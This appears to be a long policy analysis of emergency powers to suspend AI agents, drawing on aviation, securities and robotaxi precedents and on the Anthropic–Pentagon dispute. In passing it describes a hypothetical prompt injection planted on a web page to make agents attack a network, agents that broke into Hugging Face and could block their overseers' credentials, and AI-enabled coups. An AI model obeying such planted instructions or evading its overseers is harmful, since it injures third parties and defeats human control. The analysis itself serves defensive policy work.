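The FAA seems to have been right in most cases. GAO's *FAA's Use of Emergency Orders to Revoke or Suspend Operating Certificates* (1998), a report by Congress's auditors, examined 3,742 cases that began with emergency orders and closed in fiscal years 1990 to 1997. More than three-quarters ended in a suspension or revocation. In 222 cases, about 6%, the FAA took no further action or lost. These results are reassuring only if the FAA's targets had a fair chance to win, and that kind of emergency review didn't yet exist.

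GAO also found that the FAA was often slow to issue emergency orders. It issued half of them more than about four months after learning of the violation, and some more than two years after. The pilots could fly in the meantime. A lawyer writing in AOPA's *The FAA is declaring emergencies to get priority handling from the NTSB* suspects that the agency uses emergency orders to rescue cases it has left too long. This is one side's view, but a law on AI agents could easily prevent the practice by denying summary powers to an authority that has known about the problem for weeks.

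### Ten days without trading

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, can suspend trading in a share for up to ten business days if it thinks the public interest and the protection of investors require it. It doesn't have to warn the company or prove fraud first. Baker McKenzie's *U.S. SEC Halts Trading in 3 Penny Stocks Tied to Cryptocurrency* (2018) describes how the SEC used this power in February 2018 against three tiny companies that claimed to have acquired valuable assets from a firm linked to cryptocurrency.

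The Code of Federal Regulations' *Summary suspensions pursuant to Exchange Act Section 12(k)(1)(A)* lets anyone harmed by the suspension ask the SEC to end it, but the SEC reviews its own order and chooses whether to hold a hearing. The main protection is the time limit. In the 1970s the SEC got around it by issuing consecutive ten-day orders, which kept a Canadian company's shares off the market for more than a year. The Supreme Court held in *SEC v. Sloan* (1978) that the SEC couldn't keep renewing a suspension on the same facts. To revoke a share's registration, the SEC has to give notice and offer a hearing.

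However, the shares may not resume trading on the eleventh day. The law firm Perkins Coie notes that brokers must satisfy another SEC rule before they resume quoting prices, and Bloomberg Government's *SEC Foreign Firm Suspension Blitz Spurs Monthslong Trading Halts* reports much longer interruptions. An AI agent could have the same problem if merchants kept refusing it after its suspension ended.

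### Cruise's driverless cars

On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise. The car hit her, stopped, and tried to pull over to the kerb, dragging her about 20 feet. On 24 October, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's permits to test cars without a driver and to offer them to the public. The suspension took effect immediately and had no end date.

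The DMV gave two main grounds for the suspension. It considered the cars unsafe for the public, and it accused Cruise of misrepresenting safety information by showing officials a video that stopped before the dragging. Cruise insisted it had shown the whole video. A law firm hired by Cruise later concluded that staff had tried to play all of it, but a poor internet connection had probably kept officials from seeing it clearly. The firm also found that nobody from Cruise had mentioned the dragging. A hearing before the suspension might have established what the officials saw, but it wouldn't have made the cars safer in the meantime, so the DMV had good reason not to wait.

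Cruise could ask the DMV for a hearing, and the department gave it a list of steps for getting its permits back. The company didn't contest the suspension. Two days later it took its driverless cars off the road nationwide, and in November it recalled 950 vehicles to change their software. The DMV had left in place its permit for testing with a human safety driver. But General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, and Cruise never got its driverless permits back. Cruise's own conduct was much of the reason, but an open-ended suspension can become a revocation without anyone deciding to revoke.

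### Why an AI agent is different

These regulators faced the same problem that an official would face with an AI agent. Strangers were in danger, the person in charge might not admit it, and the evidence was incomplete. Each regulator also had an identifiable target, such as one pilot or one company's shares. The comparison therefore supports short suspensions of particular agents, but it supports switching off a model that thousands of firms use much more weakly.

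The FAA and the DMV were also withdrawing permission they had given. The furniture maker never asked a regulator for permission to run a purchasing agent, and the agent's credentials came from private companies. An official who cancels them interferes in other people's contracts, which requires better reasons than taking back a licence does.

Suspending an agent is less effective than grounding a pilot because the agent's owner can start another copy with a new account in minutes. A warning adds to the danger by giving the owner time to prepare the copy before the suspension. This is a good reason to skip the warning when the owner is the suspect, but not when the owner is an honest firm with a faulty agent.

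Agents can also act much faster than a hearing can be held. At 20 actions a minute, an agent would take 144,000 actions during the five days that the NTSB has to rule on an emergency. That is a reason to suspend first, but it doesn't mean the firm should then wait as long as a pilot does for a decision. An agent's logs may record every step it took, so the basic facts could be available the same afternoon.

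A suspension can also harm people who depend on the agent. Airline passengers can usually take another flight if the FAA grounds their pilot. But if an accountancy practice's agent stops on the day tax returns are due, the practice's clients may pay penalties without ever having heard of the agent or the order.

### The bill's clocks

The AI Kill Switch Act uses the same time periods as the aviation statute (48 hours, five days and 60 days), but for different purposes.

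| | FAA emergency order | SEC trading suspension | California's suspension of Cruise | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | Safety requires immediate effect | SEC thinks investors and the public interest need it | Unsafe cars and misrepresented safety information | A "covered incident" has occurred |
| **First review** | NTSB judge | The SEC itself | The DMV itself | The secretary who gave the order |
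| **Time to ask** | 2 days | Any time during the suspension | On request after the order | 48 hours |
| **Time to answer** | 5 days | At the SEC's discretion | Never tested | 5 days, and silence is a refusal |
| **Does asking pause the order?** | No, but the judge can | No | No | No |
| **Full hearing** | Within 30 days; final decision within 60 | At the SEC's discretion | Never took place | None; the company has 60 days to go to court |
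| **Automatic end** | None for a revocation | 10 business days | None | None |

A petition wouldn't pause the order, which is reasonable because otherwise any company could file one to keep its agents attacking hospitals for five more days. A petition doesn't pause the FAA's emergency orders either. But the bill lacks an independent reviewer who could quickly lift a bad order. The U.S. House text sends the petition back to the secretary, who has just decided that the order was necessary.

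The bill's 48-hour deadline leaves little time to respond. The Commerce Department's letter about the Claude models arrived on a Friday evening, so under the bill Anthropic would have had until Sunday evening. A company could probably respond in that time if it knew the evidence, but the bill doesn't require the order to include any.

Treating the secretary's silence as a refusal partly helps the company. Federal courts generally won't hear a challenge while the challenger's own request for reconsideration is pending, so a secretary who never answered could otherwise keep a company out of court. Under the bill, the company could go to the appeals court after five days at the latest and ask it to pause the order while the case continued. But the company would have no reasons from the secretary to argue against.

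Under a better rule, an order to suspend an account would lapse after five days unless an independent judge had extended it. A missed deadline might then release a dangerous agent, but the judge could extend the order for a day or two on thin evidence while the government prepared its case. If an agency can't persuade a judge to grant even that extension within five days, it probably shouldn't keep the firm's agent suspended.

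### Who may object?

The bill lets only the provider petition, so the furniture maker would depend on its provider to object. A provider with a million accounts has little reason to hire lawyers in Washington for one customer. It might prefer to drop the furniture maker and stay on good terms with the department.

The firm may not have much constitutional protection. In *O'Bannon v. Town Court Nursing Center* (1980), the Supreme Court held that residents of a nursing home had no right to a hearing before the government stopped paying the home for their care, even though they might have to move. The government was acting against the home, and the harm to the residents was indirect. If the secretary switches off a whole model, the furniture maker is in the residents' position. But if the secretary tells the provider to suspend the furniture maker's account, the firm is the target, even though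 the order goes to the provider, and it has a much stronger claim to a hearing.

The firm might try to sue under the general law on federal agencies, as Legion LegalTech tried in June. But in *Block v. Community Nutrition Institute* (1984), the Supreme Court refused to let consumers challenge federal milk prices because Congress had given that right to milk handlers but not to consumers. A court could likewise bar customers from suing here because the bill doesn't mention them.

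The SEC's rule lets any adversely affected person petition, which shows that Congress and the agencies needn't be so restrictive. The principal should have its own right to a hearing when an order names its account. Hearing every customer of a disabled model would be impossible, but customers could send written evidence of how the shutdown was harming them. The department would need that evidence anyway to judge whether its order was proportionate.

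### Secret evidence and the burden of proof

An authority may have good reason to hide how it learned what an agent was doing. In 2012 President Obama ordered Ralls, a Chinese-owned company, to sell its wind farm projects near a US Navy site in Oregon. Two years later, the federal appeals court in Washington held that Ralls should have had the chance to see and answer the unclassified evidence, but not the classified evidence. Appeals under the bill go to the same court, so a provider could probably insist on at least the same chance.

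The EU's Court of Justice set a stricter standard in its second *Kadi* judgment, in 2013. It placed the burden of proof on the authorities and required them to give at least a summary of their reasons. If they withhold evidence from the court, the court decides the case without it.

Most of the important evidence about an AI agent needn't be kept secret from its principal. The principal can see a record of the agent's actions without learning which informant or monitoring tool led the authority to them. The authority may have to keep the details of a security flaw from the public, but it could show them privately to the principal's lawyer or to an independent expert.

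American agencies assign the burden of proof differently. At the full NTSB hearing, the FAA has to prove its case. Anyone seeking to end an SEC suspension has to swear to facts showing that it isn't necessary. The bill doesn't assign the burden. The authority should bear it, since it chose to act first and the furniture maker can hardly prove that its agent never attacked anyone. But the firm holds the logs, so if it refuses to hand them over, a judge should be free to assume they would have hurt its case.

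### Getting the credential back

An expiry date on a suspension protects even a firm that can't afford a lawyer. The SEC's ten business days would be a sensible maximum for one account, with *Sloan*'s rule against renewal on the same facts unless the owner has had a hearing. Ten days may be too short to find out what a patient and deceptive AI system has done, but the authority can make that argument to a judge, and the default limit shouldn't be based on the hardest cases.

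The authority should also say at the start what would end the suspension. For the purchasing agent, the conditions might be that the firm fixes the fault, limits what the agent can access, and names a contact who is available at night. Cruise had such a list, but the AI Kill Switch Act contains no rule on reinstatement, so a company could do everything the secretary wanted and still have no right to resume.

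An order lifting a suspension can take as long to reach every merchant as the order that imposed it. In the meantime, the agent's other tokens may have expired, and some merchants may have put the agent on their own blocklists. The authority should therefore send the new order to everyone who received the original and ask for the same confirmations.

### Paying for mistakes

The old justification for acting before a hearing assumed that the victim of a mistake could recover the loss. In *North American Cold Storage Co. v. Chicago* (1908), which the U.S. Supreme Court cited in *Mallen*, the city wanted to destroy poultry that its inspectors considered rotten. The court allowed this without a prior hearing because the owner could sue for damages afterwards if the poultry had been good.

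The furniture maker would find that much harder today. Americans can sue the federal government for many kinds of negligence, but not usually over decisions that the law leaves to an official's judgement, such as whether to suspend an agent. A small firm that wins its case may recover its legal fees if the government's position was unreasonable. Article 41 of the EU Charter gives people a right to compensation for damage caused by the Union's institutions, but the claimant normally has to show a serious breach. An Iranian company that the EU had wrongly put on its sanctions list asked for millions and received €50,000.

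The U.S. House bill doesn't provide for compensation. TechTarget sensibly advises companies to consider AI shutdowns when negotiating vendor contracts, but a furniture maker has little power to change a large provider's terms.

A better law would compensate an innocent principal for its direct losses, perhaps up to a limit. The main objection is that officials worried about having to pay compensation would hesitate while an attack continued, but some hesitation would be useful. In the earlier example of a single agent, an authority that suspended at the 2.4% threshold would stop about forty innocent agents for every harmful one. At $200,000 for each mistaken four-hour suspension, it would owe $8 million, the same amount it saved by stopping the harmful agent. An agency that paid this from its own budget would have a reason to look for better evidence before suspending an agent.

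## How could the power be abused or captured, and who should hold it?

Making an agency pay for its mistakes would encourage honest officials to check their evidence. It would do less to stop an official who wants to hurt a particular firm, because the official doesn't pay personally. Outsiders can also misuse the power even when every official is honest, for example if a competitor supplies misleading evidence or an intruder breaks into the system that sends the orders. No Western government has a general power to revoke AI agents' credentials, so most of the evidence about abuse comes from similar powers.

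### Punishing a critic

An official with broad discretion can choose a target for one reason and give another. The target must then prove the real motive to judges who are reluctant to question decisions about national security. The best recent evidence is the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic. It acted under government purchasing law, but the effect on agents was similar to a revocation. Within days, the federal personnel office had blocked access to Claude, and Homeland Security had told staff to set up firewalls against it.

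US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to drop those too. Dario Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

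The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any business with Anthropic. Under this wording, if the furniture maker had sold desks to one army base, it could not have used Claude to buy glue for other customers' orders.

Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk on 3 March, under two statutes. The government's reasons were in a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary for research. He had written it the day before, after Trump and Hegseth had already announced the punishment.

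Michael argued that Anthropic wanted a say in military operations. He said its leaders had proposed that the Pentagon call them in real time for permission to cross one of the company's limits, and that one executive had questioned the use of Claude in an operation. He also warned that a supplier he couldn't trust might disable the model or hide flaws in it. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) defends the Pentagon on similar grounds. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but thinks the military can't be sure what it can do if a supplier keeps control over lawful military uses.

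Anthropic replied that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that the company had never objected to any particular operation. It had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. It also gave the court undisputed evidence that it could not alter or shut down models the Pentagon had already installed.

### Two courts and two statutes

Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts, and they disagreed.

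| | District court in California, 27 August | D.C. Circuit appeals court, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Title 10, section 3252 | Title 41, section 4713 |
| Who can create the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Procedure | The Pentagon should have given notice first | Prompt notice and a chance to object were enough |
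| Result | Designation set aside | Designation upheld, by two votes to one |

Judge Rita Lin, in California, relied heavily on the officials' own words. Michael wrote in a memo that the risk grew as Anthropic became "increasingly hostile" in the press. The day after the designation, he emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal, which seems inconsistent with suspecting the company of sabotage. When Lin asked whether ending a contract purely to silence criticism of the president would be unlawful, the government's lawyer wouldn't answer yes or no. Lin still left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

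Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the D.C. Circuit majority, accepted that the Pentagon had a real concern about the product. According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, he noted that restrictions trained into Claude had stopped it from doing tasks for government users, and that a defence system built on it might "fail to engage". Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the government had by then abandoned its claim that Anthropic could manipulate a model already in use. The majority thought it was enough that Anthropic trained the model and could supply new versions.

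Much of the disagreement comes from the two statutes. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that Katsas relied on the phrase "otherwise manipulate", which in his view doesn't require a bad motive. On that reading, a company that openly trains its model to refuse some tasks is manipulating it. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had meant to stop threats such as foreign sabotage, and that the ruling would force contractors to accept the secretary's demands or risk the label.

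Lin's account of the motive is more convincing, because the officials wrote so much of it down. The Pentagon's treatment of OpenAI also supports it. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Pentagon contracts rule out mass domestic surveillance and the use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons. Yet the Pentagon did not label OpenAI a risk. The comparison isn't exact, since the two companies' contracts may differ in who has the final say. Katsas is right that a military may refuse to depend on a product that might decline an order. That justifies buying a different product, but it doesn't justify forbidding a desk supplier to use Claude for its civilian customers.

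The designation that Katsas upheld still keeps Anthropic out of the Pentagon's systems and its contractors' defence work. On 13 October, Anthropic asked for a rehearing. It argued, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreigners into one that reaches every government contractor. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the government opposed the request on 18 November, telling the court that the case raised no broadly significant legal question. The request was still pending in late November. In California, Lin granted a permanent injunction, and National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* reported no further action there.

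Anthropic says the blacklisting has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*. It still went public in November at a value of almost $2 trillion. The next day, Michael said on television that the company was "definitely" a supply-chain risk because its terms of service ruled out things the military needed (Freedom Bunker, *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). Anthropic is big enough to survive the label and pay for lawsuits in two courts, but a furniture maker that lost its agent for criticising an official probably couldn't do either.

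### Rivals who supply the evidence

A regulator usually learns about a dangerous agent from someone with the skill to test it, often a competitor of the company that makes it. The competitor may exaggerate the danger, or report a fault while keeping quiet about the same fault in its own product.

Amazon's report on Fable 5 shows how much influence a company can have. Amazon also has models of its own, but nobody has shown that it acted in bad faith. Still, Anthropic claims that other models could do the same things, which is a reason for a regulator to run the same test on competing products before singling one out.

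Drug regulation has a clearer example. The US Federal Trade Commission accused the company ViroPharma of sending the drug regulator 43 filings between 2006 and 2012 to delay cheaper copies of its antibiotic Vancocin. The regulator eventually rejected the company's objections and approved the copies, but by then ViroPharma had kept its rivals out for years. The commission's case failed in 2019 because an appeals court held that it couldn't use that kind of lawsuit over conduct that had already ended, and ViroPharma never had to repay the profits.

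With agents, a rival could go further and cause the misconduct it reports. It could hide instructions on a product page telling any visiting agent to probe a supplier's network, wait for the furniture maker's agent to obey, and send the regulator a genuine record of the attack. This is hypothetical, but agents do sometimes follow instructions they find on web pages. The log would show only what the agent did, so the regulator would also need to see what the agent had read just before.

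The regulator should not ignore competitors' reports, because competitors often understand the system best. But it should reproduce the reported problem itself and require the informant to disclose any financial interest.

### Officials who choose the customers

Once officials start granting exceptions to a general ban, they can favour some organisations over others. When Lutnick eased the Claude order on 26 June, the organisations on his approved list could use Mythos 5 to look for weaknesses in their software, but their competitors couldn't.

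The government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to approved partners. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, objected to officials picking a company's customers. He has a commercial interest in selling to everyone, but his objection is sound. A request doesn't have to meet a statutory test, may leave no public record and gives a rejected customer no decision to appeal. Other companies also have reason to treat a request as an order once officials have shown that they can shut off a company's best models with a letter.

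There is no public evidence that officials chose organisations in either case because of their politics, but tariff exemptions show that this can happen. After the United States put tariffs on Chinese goods in 2018, importers could apply for exemptions. In *The Political Economy of Tariff Exemption Grants*, Fotak, Lee and colleagues found that companies with ties to the Republicans, who then held the White House, were more likely to get them, while companies with ties to the Democrats were less likely. This is a correlation, but it is what we would expect if officials were rewarding political allies.

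Some selection of who gets access is reasonable. A hospital may need a security tool sooner than a furniture maker, and giving a dangerous tool to a few careful users may be safer than releasing it to everyone. Favouritism is less likely if officials publish the criteria before anyone applies and let the provider decide who meets them.

### A regulator that never uses the power

The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries usually acquire regulation and have it run for their own benefit. A few firms each stand to gain millions from a rule, so they hire lobbyists, while the cost is spread over millions of people who each lose too little to fight it. Stigler tested this on American states' weight limits for lorries in the early 1930s, when lorries were starting to compete with railways. The limits tended to be higher where farmers owned many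 lorries, and where railways mostly carried goods over long distances and so faced less competition from them.

If Stigler is right, a captured regulator might use its power mainly against newcomers. Large AI companies can afford to build and certify a shutdown system, but a small competitor may not be able to. OpenAI told California's governor in October that it supported requiring "effective shutdown controls" and annual independent audits. Such rules would burden its smaller rivals more than OpenAI itself, though the company may also sincerely want safer AI.

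Daniel Carpenter and David Moss think scholars have been too quick to diagnose capture. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), which they edited, they ask for evidence that an industry deliberately moved a policy away from the public interest and towards its own. They also distinguish degrees of capture and argue that good design can limit it. OpenAI's national security strategist used to be deputy chief of staff to the defence secretary, but by their standard that does not prove capture. Governments need people who understand AI, and most of those people have worked or will work for AI companies.

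Carpenter also describes "corrosive" capture, in which an industry weakens the rules that apply to it. For agents, this could mean a regulator that suspends small firms' accounts but never acts against a large provider. Something close to this may have happened in aviation, where the FAA was much readier to ground individual pilots than the Boeing 737 MAX. In October 2018 a 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia, killing 189 people. That December, FAA analysts estimated that without a fix the aircraft could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime, but the FAA let it keep flying. In March 2019 another one crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157 people. China grounded the aircraft the next day and the European Union the day after that, but the FAA waited until 13 March.

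Capture may explain the FAA's conduct, since the agency had handed much of the work of certifying the aircraft to Boeing's own employees. Deception may also explain it, since Boeing admitted in 2021 that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about the software involved. Or FAA officials may have honestly believed that a warning to pilots would be enough until Boeing fixed the software.

Officials have had little power to shut down AI systems, so a failure to use it is still hypothetical. But the conditions for that failure exist, because a government that relies on a provider's model for its own security will hesitate to switch it off. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the White House was discussing new work with Anthropic within weeks of the designation, and the press reported that the National Security Agency and NASA were starting to use Anthropic's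 Mythos model.

### Stealing the switch

A system that can disable thousands of agents is a valuable target. An attacker who gained control of it could stop a hospital's agents and demand a ransom, or stop the agents that defend a network just before attacking it. No one is known to have used a revocation system for AI agents in this way.

However, intruders have repeatedly taken over systems that telephone companies built to give the police quick access to communications. In 2004 and 2005, someone used the wiretapping functions in Vodafone's Greek network to listen to about 100 phones, including the prime minister's. In 2024, American officials said that hackers linked to China had broken into several US telephone companies and copied some of the information that police had requested under court orders.

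Someone could forge an emergency suspension order without breaking into any system. Bloomberg reported in 2022 that Apple and Meta had given customer data the year before to hackers who sent forged emergency requests in the name of the police. Such requests don't need a court order, and the companies wanted to respond quickly. The provider should therefore be able to check a suspension order's digital signature, and call a known number before it acts on an order that covers anything as large as a whole model.

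An agent could also misuse the revocation system. The agents that broke into Hugging Face created administrator accounts there, and an agent with similar access to a revocation server could block the credentials of the people trying to stop it. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology called technical kill switches redundant in a November paper, according to Broadband Breakfast. If a provider can already suspend accounts with its ordinary tools, building a second mechanism for the government mostly gives attackers another target.

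### An off switch as political power

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) warns that a small group could use AI to seize a country. Anyone taking power by force has needed soldiers and civil servants to cooperate, and they could refuse. If AI systems did their work, a leader would need far fewer people. The paper's main concerns are AI systems that are loyal to one leader, systems with hidden loyalties, and a few people having exclusive access to powerful systems.

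A power to disable every agent could create the last of these conditions. If newspapers, courts, opposition parties and local governments all came to depend on agents, a government that declared an emergency and switched off everyone else's agents could act and communicate much faster than its opponents. Its own agents might keep working, because a provider can't withdraw a model that runs on the government's computers. Anthropic couldn't shut down the Claude models it had already delivered to the Pentagon. This danger is hypothetical and depends on a society that relies on agents much more than any does today.

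The usual reply is that providers already have this power and are less accountable for it than regulators would be. Nobody elects the head of an AI company, and the company's contracts may let it suspend a customer without a hearing. The Pentagon itself feared that a private company could shut off its AI. After the D.C. Circuit's ruling, Michael welcomed the fact that "no private company" could insert its opinions into the chain of command.

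Companies could abuse the power too, but they compete, so a political party cut off by one provider can go to another. A government order could reach every provider at once, and a government also has police, prisons and armies. The stronger argument for a public power is that it could help stop a coup, since somebody outside the plot would need a lawful way to disable the plotters' agents. This only works if the plotters don't control the power to revoke credentials.

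The scope of the power is as important as who holds it, and no single official should be able to disable all agents. An official who can only suspend one named account at a time, with a stated reason for each, can still do serious harm to a furniture maker. But to silence an opposition party, the official would have to issue hundreds of orders, each of which could be challenged or leaked.

### Who should hold it?

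Lisa Klaassen and Frazier complain that the proposals leave unclear who should hold the power. They note that after the summer's incidents, half of US adults said AI development should be paused. A frightened legislature may give the power to whichever department can act soonest, but it should also consider that department's other aims.

| Holder | Speed | Expertise | Independence | Accountability |
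|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security department | Hours | Good on cyberattacks, weaker on AI models | Low | Congress and courts, often with secret evidence |
| Trade department | Hours | Has a centre that tests models | Low, and it promotes the industry | Congress and courts |
| Independent agency | Hours, if it has staff at night | Could be high, but would take years to build | Moderate to high | Published decisions and appeals |
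| Court | Hours for a warrant, months for a full case | Low without technical advice | High | Public reasons and appeals |
| Credential issuers | Seconds to hours | High on their own credentials | Free of government, but not of commercial interests | Mostly contracts |
| Body needing two approvals | As slow as its slower half | Depends on the members | High if they have different bosses | Two named people, who may blame each other |

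The AI Kill Switch Act assigns the power to **a security department**, Homeland Security. Its cybersecurity agency, CISA, already warns companies about attacks and knows whom to call. But the president can fire the secretary at will, and security officials are used to keeping their reasons secret. The secretary could easily use the power against a critic, and would struggle to refuse a president who wanted that done.

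**A trade department** has some of the right experts. The Commerce Department's testing centre examined Fable 5's safeguards in June, and the department showed it could stop two models in an evening. But it exists partly to help American businesses sell things, which makes it more open to capture than Homeland Security. It would also have to judge complaints between companies it promotes.

**An independent agency** would have members with fixed terms and its own technical staff, but it might be less independent than it looks. In 2025 Trump dismissed both Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission, although Congress had allowed presidents to remove commissioners only for cause. An agency that regulated only AI would also deal with the same few companies every week, and Stigler would most expect capture in that situation.

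**Courts** are the most independent, but they hear only the cases people bring, lack the technical staff to find a dangerous agent themselves, and often defer to the government on security. Lin blocked the designation under section 3252 17 days after Anthropic sued. The D.C. Circuit, reviewing the other designation, took 30 days to refuse an emergency stay and more than six months to rule. In its April refusal, it weighed harm to "a single private company" against judges managing military technology during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. At oral argument in May, Katsas and Judge Neomi Rao questioned whether they could second-guess Hegseth at all, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

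**Credential issuers** can act faster than regulators. They should keep their contractual power to revoke credentials, since most incidents will need nothing more. But an issuer that also sells its own purchasing agent has a motive to suspend a competitor's, and no issuer can see all of an attack that uses credentials from several companies.

**A body that needs two approvals to act** is harder to corrupt or impersonate. For the most intrusive kinds of surveillance in Britain, a minister issues the warrant and a senior judge must approve it. An urgent warrant takes effect at once but lapses unless the judge approves it within three working days.

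Requiring two approvals reduces wrongful orders but also blocks some justified ones. Suppose each approver wrongly accepts 10% of bad requests and wrongly rejects 10% of good ones. If they decide independently, both accept a bad request only 1% of the time. But at least one rejects a good request 19% of the time, because the chance that both accept it is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%. The improvement also depends on that independence. If both approvers read the same misleading memo, they will probably make the same mistake.

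The best arrangement is probably to split the work between an agency and a judge. A public agency with technical staff would investigate and could suspend a single agent or account for 24 hours. The suspension would then end unless a judge who had no part in the investigation confirmed it. An order against a whole model would need the judge's approval first. The agency should be separate from the department that promotes the AI industry. If Congress won't create a new agency, CISA with a judge is better than Commerce alone.

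### What each safeguard costs

| Safeguard | Failure it addresses | Cost in speed |
|---|---|---|
| Court confirmation | Retaliation | None if it comes afterwards, hours if it comes first |
| Published reasons | Favouritism, and failure to act if refusals are published too | Almost none, if officials can publish later |
| Automatic expiry | Retaliation by leaving a suspension in place | None at first, but staff must prepare each renewal |
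| Audit logs | Theft and misuse by insiders | Seconds |
| Separate investigator and decider | Rivals' evidence, and retaliation | Usually a few hours |

Regulators should be able to suspend a single agent first and seek court confirmation afterward, but they should need a court's approval before suspending a whole model. By the earlier calculation, a 5% chance of harm can justify suspending one agent at once, while stopping a whole model requires far stronger evidence.

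Confirmation works poorly if the judge hears only one side. In the United States, the attorney general can start emergency surveillance of a suspected foreign agent but must apply to a special court within seven days. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found 17 significant errors or omissions in the applications to watch Carter Page, a former adviser to Trump's 2016 campaign. The judges had approved every application. An official who asks a judge to confirm a suspension should therefore have to disclose the evidence in the firm's favour, and face penalties for leaving it out.

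Published reasons helped Anthropic more than any other safeguard, although Trump and Hegseth published theirs as boasts. Lin could compare their posts with the later memo and see that the justification had changed. A more careful official would write a bland paragraph about security, which would give a court less evidence. Reasons still help guard against favouritism, because a rejected hospital can compare its case with a neighbouring hospital's. If publishing the details would help attackers, officials can publish the legal grounds at once and the technical evidence after the provider has fixed the flaw.

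**Expiry** forces officials to keep justifying a suspension, which makes one imposed out of spite tedious to maintain. The designation that Lin set aside had no end date. The risk is that a busy agency may miss a deadline and let a dangerous agent restart. Renewals can also become a formality when there are many of them, so the agency should have to add new evidence or report what it has done since the last renewal.

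**Audit logs** should record who requested and approved each order and which credentials it affected. Someone outside the agency should keep a copy, because a thief with administrator access could erase the agency's own record. After DigiNotar, Google engineers developed public logs of website certificates so that website owners could spot false ones. A public log of suspension orders could work the same way, with sensitive names hidden until a court released them. It wouldn't prevent a theft, but the agency would notice an order that none of its staff had given, perhaps within minutes.

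**Separating the investigator from the decision-maker** would have made the biggest difference in the Pentagon dispute. Michael negotiated with Anthropic, failed to get the terms he wanted, and then wrote the risk assessment. Anthropic could object afterwards, but the Pentagon reviewed its own decision and reaffirmed it on 3 June (Foretek 2026, *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation*). According to the Vanguard USA's account of the rehearing petition, the D.C. Circuit majority excused the missing steps before the designation because they "would not have affected" Hegseth's decision. That may be true, since Hegseth had announced the result four days earlier, but a decision-maker with no stake in the contract might have asked how Anthropic could sabotage a model it couldn't access.

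A second official needs perhaps two hours to read the file in a simple case. The agency can avoid that delay by letting the investigator impose a short suspension that only the second official can extend. Separating the two roles also helps guard against misuse by rivals, since an investigator who has worked closely with an informant for weeks may no longer notice that the informant sells a competing product.

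Four of the five safeguards make the power harder to use, so they do nothing about a regulator too friendly with the industry to act. The fifth, publishing refusals, helps with this problem. A victim should be able to ask the agency to suspend an agent and get a written answer within, say, two days. If the agency declined to act against a large provider and the same agents attacked a hospital a week later, the public could read the agency's reasons for declining.

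## What can be done if the principal refuses, cannot be found or is abroad?

An agency that decides to suspend an agent needs somebody to carry out the decision. If the furniture maker's owner reads the order and switches the agent off, the agent stops within minutes. But the owner may refuse, may have closed the workshop and left the agent running, or may live in a country where the order has no legal force. The agency must then find somebody else with control over the agent, or act on its own.

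### Who can reach the switch

Feldgoise and colleagues, at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, group the ways to stop an AI system by level, from the chips and buildings it runs on to the software and networks through which it acts. Each level has at least one "intervention owner", the party with technical control, which isn't always the company that developed the system. Measures at each level can be narrow or broad.

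Colgan and colleagues arrange similar measures as a ladder of six steps, from monitoring the system to cutting its electricity, and explain how each could fail. The table draws on both accounts and adds some examples for the purchasing agent. The harness is the software that turns a model into an agent by giving it memory and tools.

| Level | Who controls it | Narrow measure | Broad measure | Why it may fail |
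|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credentials | Provider, bank, merchant | Cancel one token | Close the firm's accounts | Nobody has a full list of the agent's credentials |
| Harness | Usually the principal | Remove one tool | Stop every agent that uses the harness | The principal refuses |
| Model | Provider | Reject one customer's requests | Switch the model off for everyone | Other people have copies |
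| Data centre | Its operator | Disconnect one chip or server | Shut down the building | The operator is unwilling or unreachable |
| Network | Internet carriers and exchanges | Block one address | Cut the links among many addresses | One carrier doesn't act |
| Electricity | Utility or grid operator | Cut off one building | Cut off a district | The building has backup power |

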